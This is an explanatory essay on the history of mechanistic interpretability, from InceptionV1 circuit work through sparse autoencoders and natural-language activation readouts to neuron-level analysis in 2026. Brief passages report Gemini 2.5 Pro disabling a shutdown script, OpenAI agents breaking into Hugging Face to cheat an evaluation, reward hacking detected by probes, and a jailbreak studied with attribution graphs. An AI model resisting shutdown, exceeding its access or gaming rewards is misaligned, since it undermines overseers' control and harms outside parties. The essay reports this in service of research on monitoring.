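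| The curve circuit contains the weight | About 50,000 weights | 0.7% of 7 million weights |
| The neuron belongs to the curve family | 10 neurons | 0.2% of 5,800 neurons |

The 30% figure comes from Olah's talk and is the team's own judgement. Olah also said the team understood about 80% of early vision. If early vision means the first 1,056 neurons, the team understood about 845 of them. That leaves about 2,150 understood neurons among the roughly 8,950 later ones, or 24%, so the share understood fell steeply with depth. Nobody has published how many of the 3,000 understood neurons had a traced mechanism as well as a label.

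Counting weights gives a much lower figure, partly because the later layers are wider and so have far more connections. The first five layers hold 18% of the neurons but only about a tenth of the weights. Even within those five layers, which the team knew best, the curve circuit accounts for only about 7% of the weights. Many of the unexplained weights are close to zero and may do very little, but anyone who wanted to replace the whole model with readable code, as Olah once imagined, would have to show that they can be ignored.

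None of these figures measures how much of the model's behaviour researchers can explain. Researchers can label many neurons in a model and still be unable to explain some of what it does. Several members of the team ran into this in 2021 when they studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. They labelled many of its neurons, including one that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". CLIP can also often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but the team found neither a San Francisco neuron nor a combination of neurons that would account for this.

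### How long would the whole model take?

Olah's team had five people and began working on InceptionV1's circuits in 2018. If all five had worked on nothing else for two years, they would have spent 10 researcher-years, or 18,000 hours, which is 6 hours for each of the 3,000 neurons they understood quite well. The true figure is probably lower, because they also built software and worked on other projects. At 2 hours per neuron, the total would be 6,000 hours, which fits the team's statement that it had spent thousands of hours studying neurons.

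The curve detectors took far longer. The researchers expected to understand the family in a week, but they spent months. If this means 3 to 12 months of full-time work for one person, the ten neurons took 450 to 1,800 hours, or 45 to 180 hours each. The table extends these rates to all 10,000 neurons and adds a rate for a quick look of five minutes per neuron, which is about what many neurons in the early layers received.

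| Depth of study | Hours per neuron | Whole model in hours | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look | 0.08 | 830 | 0.5 |
| Understood quite well | 2–6 | 20,000–60,000 | 11–33 |
| Studied like the curve detectors | 45–180 | 450,000–1,800,000 | 250–1,000 |

The upper end of the last row is about as much work as the entire field has done so far, and all of it would go into one small model from 2014. That estimate is probably too high for neurons of similar complexity. The months spent on curves also produced methods that work on other neurons, and Olah and colleagues could apply all seven of their tests to another family with only small changes. *Curve Detectors* adds that the basics were clear at first glance and the remaining time went into details. It also suggests that a complete investigation would fill a book.

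The middle row is more surprising. The 7,000 neurons that remained in 2020 would have taken 8 to 23 researcher-years at 2 to 6 hours each. Any large AI company could have paid for that. If the later neurons had been as readable as the early ones, InceptionV1 would have been a clear case of neglect, because a larger team could have divided up the neurons and finished in a year or two.

Machines could have done some of the labelling. Robohub's *Peering into neural networks* describes a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that identifies what the neurons in a vision model respond to. The first version relied on reviewers hired online, but the researchers fully automated it two years later. It compares a neuron's activations with images in which people have already marked objects, textures and colours. This is fast, but it can only identify concepts that people have marked.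 The best match for one InceptionV1 neuron was "cat", although to Olah's team it looked like a detector for left-pointing whiskers. Other neurons looked like ordinary curve detectors but were weakly matched with objects that such an early layer was unlikely to recognise.

### Why did the work stop?

Nobody finished reverse engineering InceptionV1. In 2020, Olah counted more than 300 members in the project's public chat channel, but only about 20 were active, and about 10 researchers had circuits projects under way. The channel had more than 600 members by January 2021. Distill went on hiatus that July, and by then Olah had left OpenAI for Anthropic, where his team worked on language models.

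This was partly a choice about what mattered, since language models were improving quickly and seemed likely to affect the world more than an old image classifier. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) described the vision research as something he had been fortunate to do in the past. By then he thought the field's usefulness for safety would depend on solving superposition, and he saw much more of it in language models than in vision models.

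The difficulty of InceptionV1's late layers was another reason for the team to stop. Cammarata recalls that almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, and that the layer seemed so full of arbitrary mixtures that it was unclear how to study it. A team ten times as large, using the same methods, might have finished the early layers quickly and then got stuck on the late ones.

The records don't show which reason mattered more. The team switched to language models before anyone had made a large, sustained attempt to explain the late layers, so the lack of an explanation is weak evidence that nobody could have found one.

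### Later work on vision models

A few researchers returned to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, which had become popular for studying language models. Gorton, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), applied them to the early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family. Researchers had missed these because each corresponds to a combination of neurons instead of a single one. The method also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

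So even the most carefully studied family in the best-understood part of the model had been incomplete. It is less clear what the new detectors are. A curve that lies between the preferred angles of two neurons will partly activate both, and a sparse autoencoder with spare capacity may give that combination its own feature. In that case, the autoencoder has divided the range of angles more finely without finding any hidden curve detectors. If later layers were shown to use the combinations separately, that would be better evidence that they are real parts of the mechanism.

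Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, moved on to layers 4a to 4e. Each of these layers is split into parallel branches, and similar neurons tend to gather in the same branch. The Distill team had noticed, for example, that one branch of layer 4a seems to specialise in three-dimensional shapes. Bozoukov found more examples of this in all five layers, but still called it an enigma in the later part of the model. The paper has a single author, at a community college in California, which suggests how little work was being done on the late layers by 2025.

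Olah speculated in 2019 that newer vision models are easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They showed people example images that activate a neuron strongly or weakly, and asked them to judge which of two new images would activate it more. By this measure, none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, although some were much larger or had been trained on far more data. The most recent ones seemed slightly harder.

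This is better evidence than the handful of comparisons behind Olah's conjecture, because many people made the judgements and their answers could be wrong. It counts against the idea that models automatically become more interpretable as they improve. But the test covers only labelling from example images. Someone could pass it without any idea of how the neuron works, or fail it because the examples were badly chosen.

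### InceptionV1, retrained

In October 2026 Cammarata reported that he had retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. He judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer to be easily interpretable, whereas he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original model.

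Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition had caused the mess, the small versions should have been the most tangled. Instead, he found that their neurons stood for broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, whereas a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

On this account, the late layers were unreadable mainly because the original network had learned badly, and the tools of the time made them look even worse. The Distill team had seen a hint of this in 2020, when it found that the edge detectors in InceptionV1's first layer were messier than those in other models. The team suspected that the training signal had not reached the early layers properly. InceptionV1 predates several techniques that have made deep networks easier to train.

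Cammarata also went back to the circuit that had introduced the idea of superposition. In this circuit, a neuron in layer 4c detects cars, and its signal spreads in the next layer over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. He and Olah found the circuit in 2019 and concluded that the network was storing the car signal in the dog neurons to save neurons, and that later layers could separate the two again. According to Cammarata, no later neuron recovers the car signal from the dog neurons, and he now regards the circuit as ordinary generalisation. It was also the only example he had seen, and he knows of no other published one.

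The researchers made this mistake even though they had the right labels and could see the weights. They misunderstood what the connections were for, which depended on neurons later in the network. Tracing a mechanism backwards from a neuron shows how the network computes something, but finding out how the network uses the result also requires tracing forwards.

Labels can change too. In 2020 Olah and colleagues said the neuron for cats and cars was not responding to anything the two have in common. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Both explanations came from experienced researchers. Testing the neuron on drawings of plain V shapes, as earlier experiments did with drawn curves, would help decide between them. If a plain V doesn't activate the neuron, the new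 label is wrong or at least incomplete.

"Easily interpretable" therefore means that a knowledgeable person can look at a neuron and describe what it responds to. The team could do that for the curve detectors at first glance, but needed months to explain how they worked. The last layer may also be easier to interpret than others. It has about a thousand neurons and sits just before the output, which has a thousand categories, so a well-trained network might end up with neurons there that resemble the categories people chose. Neurons in the middle of the network are a harder test, but Cammarata says the retrained model is broadly readable there as well. He calls it the first network of any complexity that he feels he mostly understands.

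That is still one researcher's judgement, in an essay he calls a working hypothesis, and critics have disputed how much follows from it. Zimmermann and colleagues' results don't directly contradict Cammarata's, because they compared models that differed in many ways at once, while he changed the architecture and kept the size and data fixed. One check would be to give his retrained model to volunteers like theirs. If the volunteers did no better on it than on the original, its neurons would be easy to interpret only for someone who had spent years looking at them.

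If Cammarata is right, the late layers of InceptionV1 were an accident of one badly trained model, and researchers misdirected their effort by drawing conclusions from them about neural networks in general. The earlier estimate of 11 to 33 researcher-years would also be realistic for the retrained version. Goodfire had 29 people in 2025, so a company of that size could reach a good understanding of every neuron in about a year. Studying every neuron as deeply as the curve detectors were studied would take the same 29 people between 9 and 34 years.

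## What did the larger effort on language models achieve?

The field turned from vision models to language models just as it began to grow. The number of people reverse engineering networks full time probably rose more than sevenfold between 2020 and 2025, which makes these years a rough natural experiment. If a shortage of people was the main problem in 2020, researchers should have explained models much faster as their numbers grew.

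Researchers learned a lot about language models, and some of their tools now help companies catch misbehaviour. But nobody came close to fully explaining a large model. By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the largest, had stopped treating full explanation as their main goal.

### Circuits traced by hand

A language model splits text into tokens and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The layers contain neurons, as in a vision model, and also attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

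The best-known circuit of the early years completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, gets this right. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers a third group of heads away from "John", so that they copy the remaining name into the prediction.

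The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%. When the team replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name. The circuit explains this one behaviour well on sentences built from a few templates, but it doesn't fully explain the 26 heads, because they do other things on other text.

The team also found that when they removed the heads that copy the name, other heads did much of the copying instead. Researchers call this self-repair. It makes experiments harder to interpret, because someone who removes an important part and sees little change may wrongly conclude that the part does nothing.

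### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers also wanted a way to break a whole layer into readable parts at once, and sparse autoencoders seemed to offer one. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations at one token as a list of numbers, x, and calculates how active each feature in its dictionary is:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a direction in the activations, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original list by adding up another direction, dᵢ, for each active feature, plus a constant:

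x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

In the standard design, training adjusts the directions and constants to keep two quantities small. One is the squared difference between x and x̂. The other is the total activity, f₁ + f₂ + …. Keeping this sum small pushes most features to zero. Without that constraint, the autoencoder could copy the activations perfectly and leave them as unreadable as before.

In the earlier example of five features stored in two numbers, an autoencoder with five dictionary entries could learn the five directions, and setting each bᵢ to −0.31 would remove the interference between neighbours. When one feature is active, the autoencoder would then show only that feature, while the neurons show a mixture.

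*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had been testing the method on a model with one layer and 512 neurons. The largest dictionary for Sonnet had 34 million features for a single layer in the middle of the model, and fewer than 300 of them were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers forced it to a high value, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

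No team could label all these features by hand. About 65% of the 34 million never activated in a large sample of text, which leaves about 12 million. Labelling those at five minutes each would take a million hours, or about 550 researcher-years, so researchers now use language models to do it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source system that writes an explanation for each feature and then scores the explanation.

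A readable label is weak evidence that a feature matters to the model. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of comparisons found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

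### What the autoencoders miss

The features found in Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Anthropic estimated that finding every feature with the same method would take far more computing power than training the model did.

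Larger dictionaries reduce the error slowly. OpenAI's researchers fitted a curve to the results from their GPT-4 autoencoders. It implies that ten times the computing power removes only about 18% of the removable error, and that roughly 9% of the variance would stay unexplained at any scale. The curve was fitted to only one design, and another could do better.

Researchers also test the reconstruction x̂ by substituting it for x in the model and measuring how much the model's loss rises. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The rise usually looks small, but Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that this is misleading because large models differ from much weaker ones by only small amounts of loss.

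For example, suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.7 because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose the remaining 0.3 grows by a factor of 1.41 with each tenfold reduction in training compute, which is close to what researchers have measured. A ruined model that spreads its guesses evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. The common measure "loss recovered" scores the spliced model on a scale from the ruined model (0%) to the original (100%).

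| Loss with the reconstruction | Typical probability of the right token | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 13.5% | 100% | All of it |
| 2.12 | 12.0% | 98.6% | A tenth |
| 2.30 | 10.0% | 96.6% | A hundredth |
| 2.55 | 7.8% | 93.8% | A thousandth |
| 2.89 | 5.5% | 89.8% | A ten-thousandth |

An autoencoder that recovers 90% of the loss may therefore leave a leading model performing no better than one a student could train. The best result Bushnaq knew of was OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, which left the model performing as if it had been trained with a tenth of the compute. He guessed that most other dictionaries left their models with the equivalent of between a hundredth and a tenth, or worse. Those figures are for an autoencoder in one layer, but tracing a circuit requires autoencoders in several layers, and their errors can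 add up.

Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 work, basically agreed and said that loss recovered gives misleadingly large numbers. Nanda also agreed, but noted that the right curve for converting loss into compute is usually hard to find. He guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite the damage. A model trained with a tenth of the compute also keeps more than a tenth of the mechanisms, since it still does many of the same things. But Bushnaq's calculation is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to replace the network with a readable copy that works equally well.

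### Attribution graphs

A dictionary lists a model's features but doesn't show how they work together. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to find the connections. They replaced the neurons in every layer with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict what the neurons will add to the residual stream. For a single prompt, they could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. A diagram of these contributions is called an attribution graph.

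A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which led it to answer Austin. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered Sacramento. Anthropic also examined a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The model had identified the request as dangerous well before it was able to steer the conversation away from it.

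The team estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. These were short prompts chosen by researchers, so the result doesn't mean that the graphs explain a quarter of what the model does. Even the successful graphs left out much of the computation. For instance, the method takes as given which tokens each attention head attends to, so it can't explain why the head attends to them.

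Researchers needed a few hours to understand each graph, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Suppose 50 words take three hours and the work grows only in proportion to length. A 100,000-word record of an AI agent's work would then take 6,000 hours, or more than three years of work for one researcher.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Google DeepMind's team had expected sparse autoencoders to help with practical tasks. In one test, the team predicted that a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations) would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary probe if it was built on a few readable features. The team reports that this prediction was mostly false, and that results were similarly poor for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model).

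The autoencoders were more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. They revealed, for example, that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. But when researchers knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods worked better, according to Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team gave the technique lower priority because it didn't seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in it.

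These results are evidence against sparse autoencoders as an all-purpose tool. They are weaker evidence that reverse engineering is intrinsically difficult, because a detailed account of a mechanism could be correct and still be less useful than a probe for detecting one concept.

The team gave other reasons for its broader change of priorities in December 2025, including superposition across layers, self-repair, and persistent reconstruction errors. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use external tools, which means that much of their computation now passes through text and other programs. Networks designed to be readable from the start had improved, but the team saw no sign that they would become efficient enough for leading models.

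In one investigation, the team used the new approach to answer a safety question without looking inside the network. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's models, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

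Google DeepMind didn't rule out that full reverse engineering would succeed with more time and investment, and it still wanted some people to pursue it. One critic, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of problems in AI safety, replied that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. Another commenter objected to Google DeepMind's focus on work that is useful within ten years, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers must beat simpler methods on practical tasks, work survives if it scores well, whether or not it produces understanding.

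This last objection has some merit, because the team's previous measure had also misled it. But a practical task at least has a result that someone wants, while the team couldn't say how useful a slightly better reconstruction was.

### Anthropic's change and the new readouts

In 2025 Amodei described the long-term aim as something like an MRI scan for AI, and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Lindsey was more guarded in December 2026, saying that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult but that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. The need for interpretability was also growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

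*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the translation method, which uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it in English. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. These descriptions replace the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so nobody has to label millions of features afterwards.

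Anthropic's researchers first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude, after which the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. The gain was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling added about the same amount. On that pattern, the tenth doubling requires 512 times as many additional steps as the first.

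The descriptions helped solve a problem in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before any Russian appeared in the answer, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

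They can also be false. In one case they got the period of Korean history right but named a specific historical source that the text didn't mention. Extra training improved the reconstructions but left the rate of false claims about the text roughly unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and check important findings with other methods. In one check, attribution graphs supported a description of the model ignoring a calculator tool's wrong answer and relying on its own.

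Even an accurate description of what an activation contains doesn't explain how the weights produced it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states this limitation in its title. Other researchers are working on making the descriptions more accurate. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters, trained by a new method, decoded activations from larger models better than translators built from those larger models.

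The Jacobian lens is a simpler readout. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes relative to a small change in each input number. If raising one activation by 0.1 raises the model's score for "Paris" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another, the entries are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. Researchers average these tables over many positions in many texts to get one fixed table for each layer, which converts activations into a ranking of words.

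Some positions add mostly noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar activations, calculated a separate table for each group, and combined the tables with weights that mostly discard the bad ones. Their lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Both lenses appeared in 2026, so this line of work was moving quickly.

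Companies have begun to monitor models with these tools. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is earning its reward by cheating. Anthropic runs production monitors based on translated activations, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, because many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

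### A wall or a different goal?

| Year | Method | Model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Hand-traced circuit | GPT-2 small | 87% of performance on one behaviour |
| 2024 | Sparse autoencoder | Claude 3 Sonnet | At least 65% of variance in one layer |
| 2024 | Sparse autoencoder | GPT-4 | Performance worth a tenth of training compute, one layer |
| 2025 | Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Insight into about a quarter of prompts tried |
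| 2026 | Natural language autoencoders | Three Claude models | 60–80% of variance in one layer |

The table shows that researchers kept moving to larger models and that none of these methods accounts for everything in even one layer. The units in the table differ too much to show whether coverage rose.

One interpretation is that the field stalled. Nanda concluded in his 2025 interview with Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead. The slow decline in reconstruction error also suggests poor returns, at least for this method. Two leading teams reached similar conclusions, which supports this interpretation, but they didn't reach them independently. Lindsey commented on a draft of Google DeepMind's post, and both teams had already put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders.

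The other interpretation is that the effort succeeded at a different goal. In 2020 nobody could read a plain-English description of a language model's internal state. By 2026 such descriptions had helped find a fault in the training data of a leading model. This is progress on monitoring, though nobody has shown that any readout meets the rough 90% standard Nanda suggested.

Both interpretations are partly right. The larger effort was useful for monitoring, but its results on full explanation were disappointing. Because so much of the effort went into dictionaries, we can't tell whether the problem or the method was to blame. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in modern language models are readable without a dictionary, a good part of that work was misdirected.

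The experiment also has serious confounds. Models grew enormously between 2022 and 2026, so explaining the same share of a newer model would have been an achievement. But better models also provided better tools. A natural language autoencoder consists of copies of the model it describes, and it learns its first descriptions from a capable model. Some of the recent speed therefore came from general progress in AI and would have been impossible in 2020, however many people had worked on interpretability.

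Safety needs also became more urgent. According to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. A team that has to explain such an incident within weeks will choose a quick readout even if it believes a full explanation is possible in ten years. The changes in priority are therefore better evidence about what companies needed in 2026 than about what a longer effort could achieve.

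A cleaner experiment would have kept the model fixed while the number of researchers grew. A team could have traced the behaviours of GPT-2 small one after another and recorded whether the hundredth took less time than the tenth. That would have given a direct estimate of the returns to effort, but researchers moved on to larger models.

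## Did the field spend years on the wrong unit of analysis?

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders because they believed that a language model's own neurons were nearly unreadable. In October and November 2026, three studies concluded that most neurons are readable. If they are right, some of the field's slowness came from building a substitute for the network instead of studying the network itself.

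### How neurons got a bad name

Anthropic (2022) reported that clean neurons seemed rare in large language models. A year later, two teams put numbers on the problem.

At OpenAI, Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the labelling of neurons in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 passages that made a neuron in GPT-2 XL fire strongly, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and guessed how strongly the neuron would fire at each token of a passage. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. A score of 0.7 means that the guesses account for about half of the variance in the activations (0.7² = 0.49). Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7 on the study's most generous measure.

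In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a team member read sets of examples without knowing whether each came from a neuron or a dictionary feature. The rater gave each up to 14 points, based on their confidence in the explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the effect on the model's output. The median dictionary feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis.

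Both tests were demanding. In the OpenAI study, a neuron could fail because it had no simple meaning, or because GPT-4 explained it poorly or predicted its activity badly from a good explanation. The models being studied were also primitive. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and Anthropic's model had a single layer, which leaves little room to build complicated concepts out of simpler ones.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three observations that turned researchers away from neurons. Neurons fire on unrelated inputs, and automated explanations of them often fit poorly. Models seem to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, seem to involve many neurons at once.

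In 2023, the evidence suggested that dictionary features were a much better unit, and companies built products on them too. Goodfire's Ember, launched in December 2024, let customers adjust features that sparse autoencoders had found in Llama 3.3 70B, according to Contrary Research. But the dictionaries then proved disappointing in practice. *Methodological disaster zone*, a post on the blog of Christopher Potts of Stanford, mentions that they do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, which tests how well methods steer models and detect concepts.

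### Two poles for each neuron

Most newer language models use a neuron that calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, called the gate (g) and the up value (u), and combines them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. With g = 4, the activation is about 7.9 when u = 2 and about −7.9 when u = −2. With g = −4, it is close to zero for both values of u. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, so a strong negative activation has the opposite effect to a strong positive one. Cammarata therefore counts each neuron as two poles, which may respond to different things.

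From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, so that remainder is 65,000 to 130,000 poles. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

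Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts responding to new, related things as it develops. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A rater who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. A comment on *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes a similar joke about entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. A neuron that tracked entropy would seem to respond to unrelated events, such as two gases mixing, to somebody who had never heard of it.

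This kind of explanation is risky because an imaginative person can connect almost any two things. The "do it yourself" case is convincing because researchers can now watch neurons change during training. Without such a record for a neuron in a trained model, a chain of associations may sound plausible without being true.

The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron that fires strongly for Donald Trump fires weakly for MAGA hats and for people connected with him, and a strict rater might count those as separate concepts. In the smaller samples that Cammarata studied more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations. He advises against treating any single score as precise.

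We can't read the change from 1.7% to 90% as a fiftyfold improvement, because Bills and colleagues tested whether a short explanation could predict activations, while Cammarata judged whether a pole has one main job. If a neuron's two poles have different jobs, Cammarata counts two successes, but anyone counting whole neurons would record one neuron with two meanings. The older models mostly avoided this complication because their neurons hardly ever produced large negative numbers.

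### Which activations matter?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, tested the claim more rigorously in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many groups of neurons (experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

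A small rise in loss can mean a lot of damage, as Bushnaq argued about sparse autoencoders. For the example model with a loss of 2.0, a rise of 2.9% is equivalent to training with about 31% of the compute. That reduction is significant, but the best GPT-4 dictionary caused a larger one in a single layer.

In the test, most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This makes it easier to defend Cammarata's emphasis on strong activations, because a description can leave out weak ones if they hardly affect the model. The test does not show what a neuron represents.

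To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the network drive a neuron and which later parts use its output. They then grouped cases with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with far larger effects than the others. But the team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes.

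### Descriptions that make predictions

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since even a label as vague as "American geography" would distinguish a passage about Colorado from a recipe. The same accuracy would also produce mostly false alarms if the neuron rarely fired. If a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95% of those and 95% of the rest, it will flag 95 of the 100 but also 4,995 of the other 99,900, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct.

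In the harder simulation test, the team removed a neuron, measured the damage to the model, and then put back activations that another model had guessed from the description. Where the neuron fired strongly, the guesses repaired 73% of the damage that is repairable in this kind of test, so their share of the total damage may be lower. This test is the closest match to the 2023 procedure because both require a guess for each token. But it scores the guesses by their effect on the model and leaves out the weak activations that may have lowered the 2023 scores.

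The descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is better evidence than the 95% figure, because a description that only summarized known examples would be a poor guide to writing stronger ones. The paper also reports baselines with random directions, the kind of comparison that Méloux and colleagues recommend.

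### What a neuron does with its output

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, focused on what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the token "John", although its inputs seem as unrelated as those of the neuron for cats and cars. The automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

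Researchers who used the Jacobian lens to interpret neurons' outputs found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, which suggests that the layers share a code. Recalling a fact involved many neurons, and the researchers usually had to change many of them before the model got the fact wrong. But these neurons generally stood for related concepts, so a person could still follow how the model recalled the fact.

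The 1% is a share of sampled cases, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. The lens also translates outputs into words, so it may work badly for a neuron whose effect doesn't correspond to any word. Still, the John neuron clearly shows how looking only at inputs can make an orderly neuron seem disorderly. Cammarata had a similar experience with a neuron for the Titanic, which appeared to have unrelated functions because his tool analyzed only the preceding text. The neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

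In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tested neurons on safety tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given further training. Sparse autoencoders had also done worse than simple classifiers at detecting known concepts, so changing the unit hasn't removed that weakness. But neurons are already part of the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder takes a great deal of computing power to train.

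Researchers had found some of this earlier. Nine months before Cammarata's essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. Tigges and colleagues also cite studies of neurons from 2021 onwards. So a minority of the field kept studying neurons while most of it focused on dictionaries.

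### What the critics dispute

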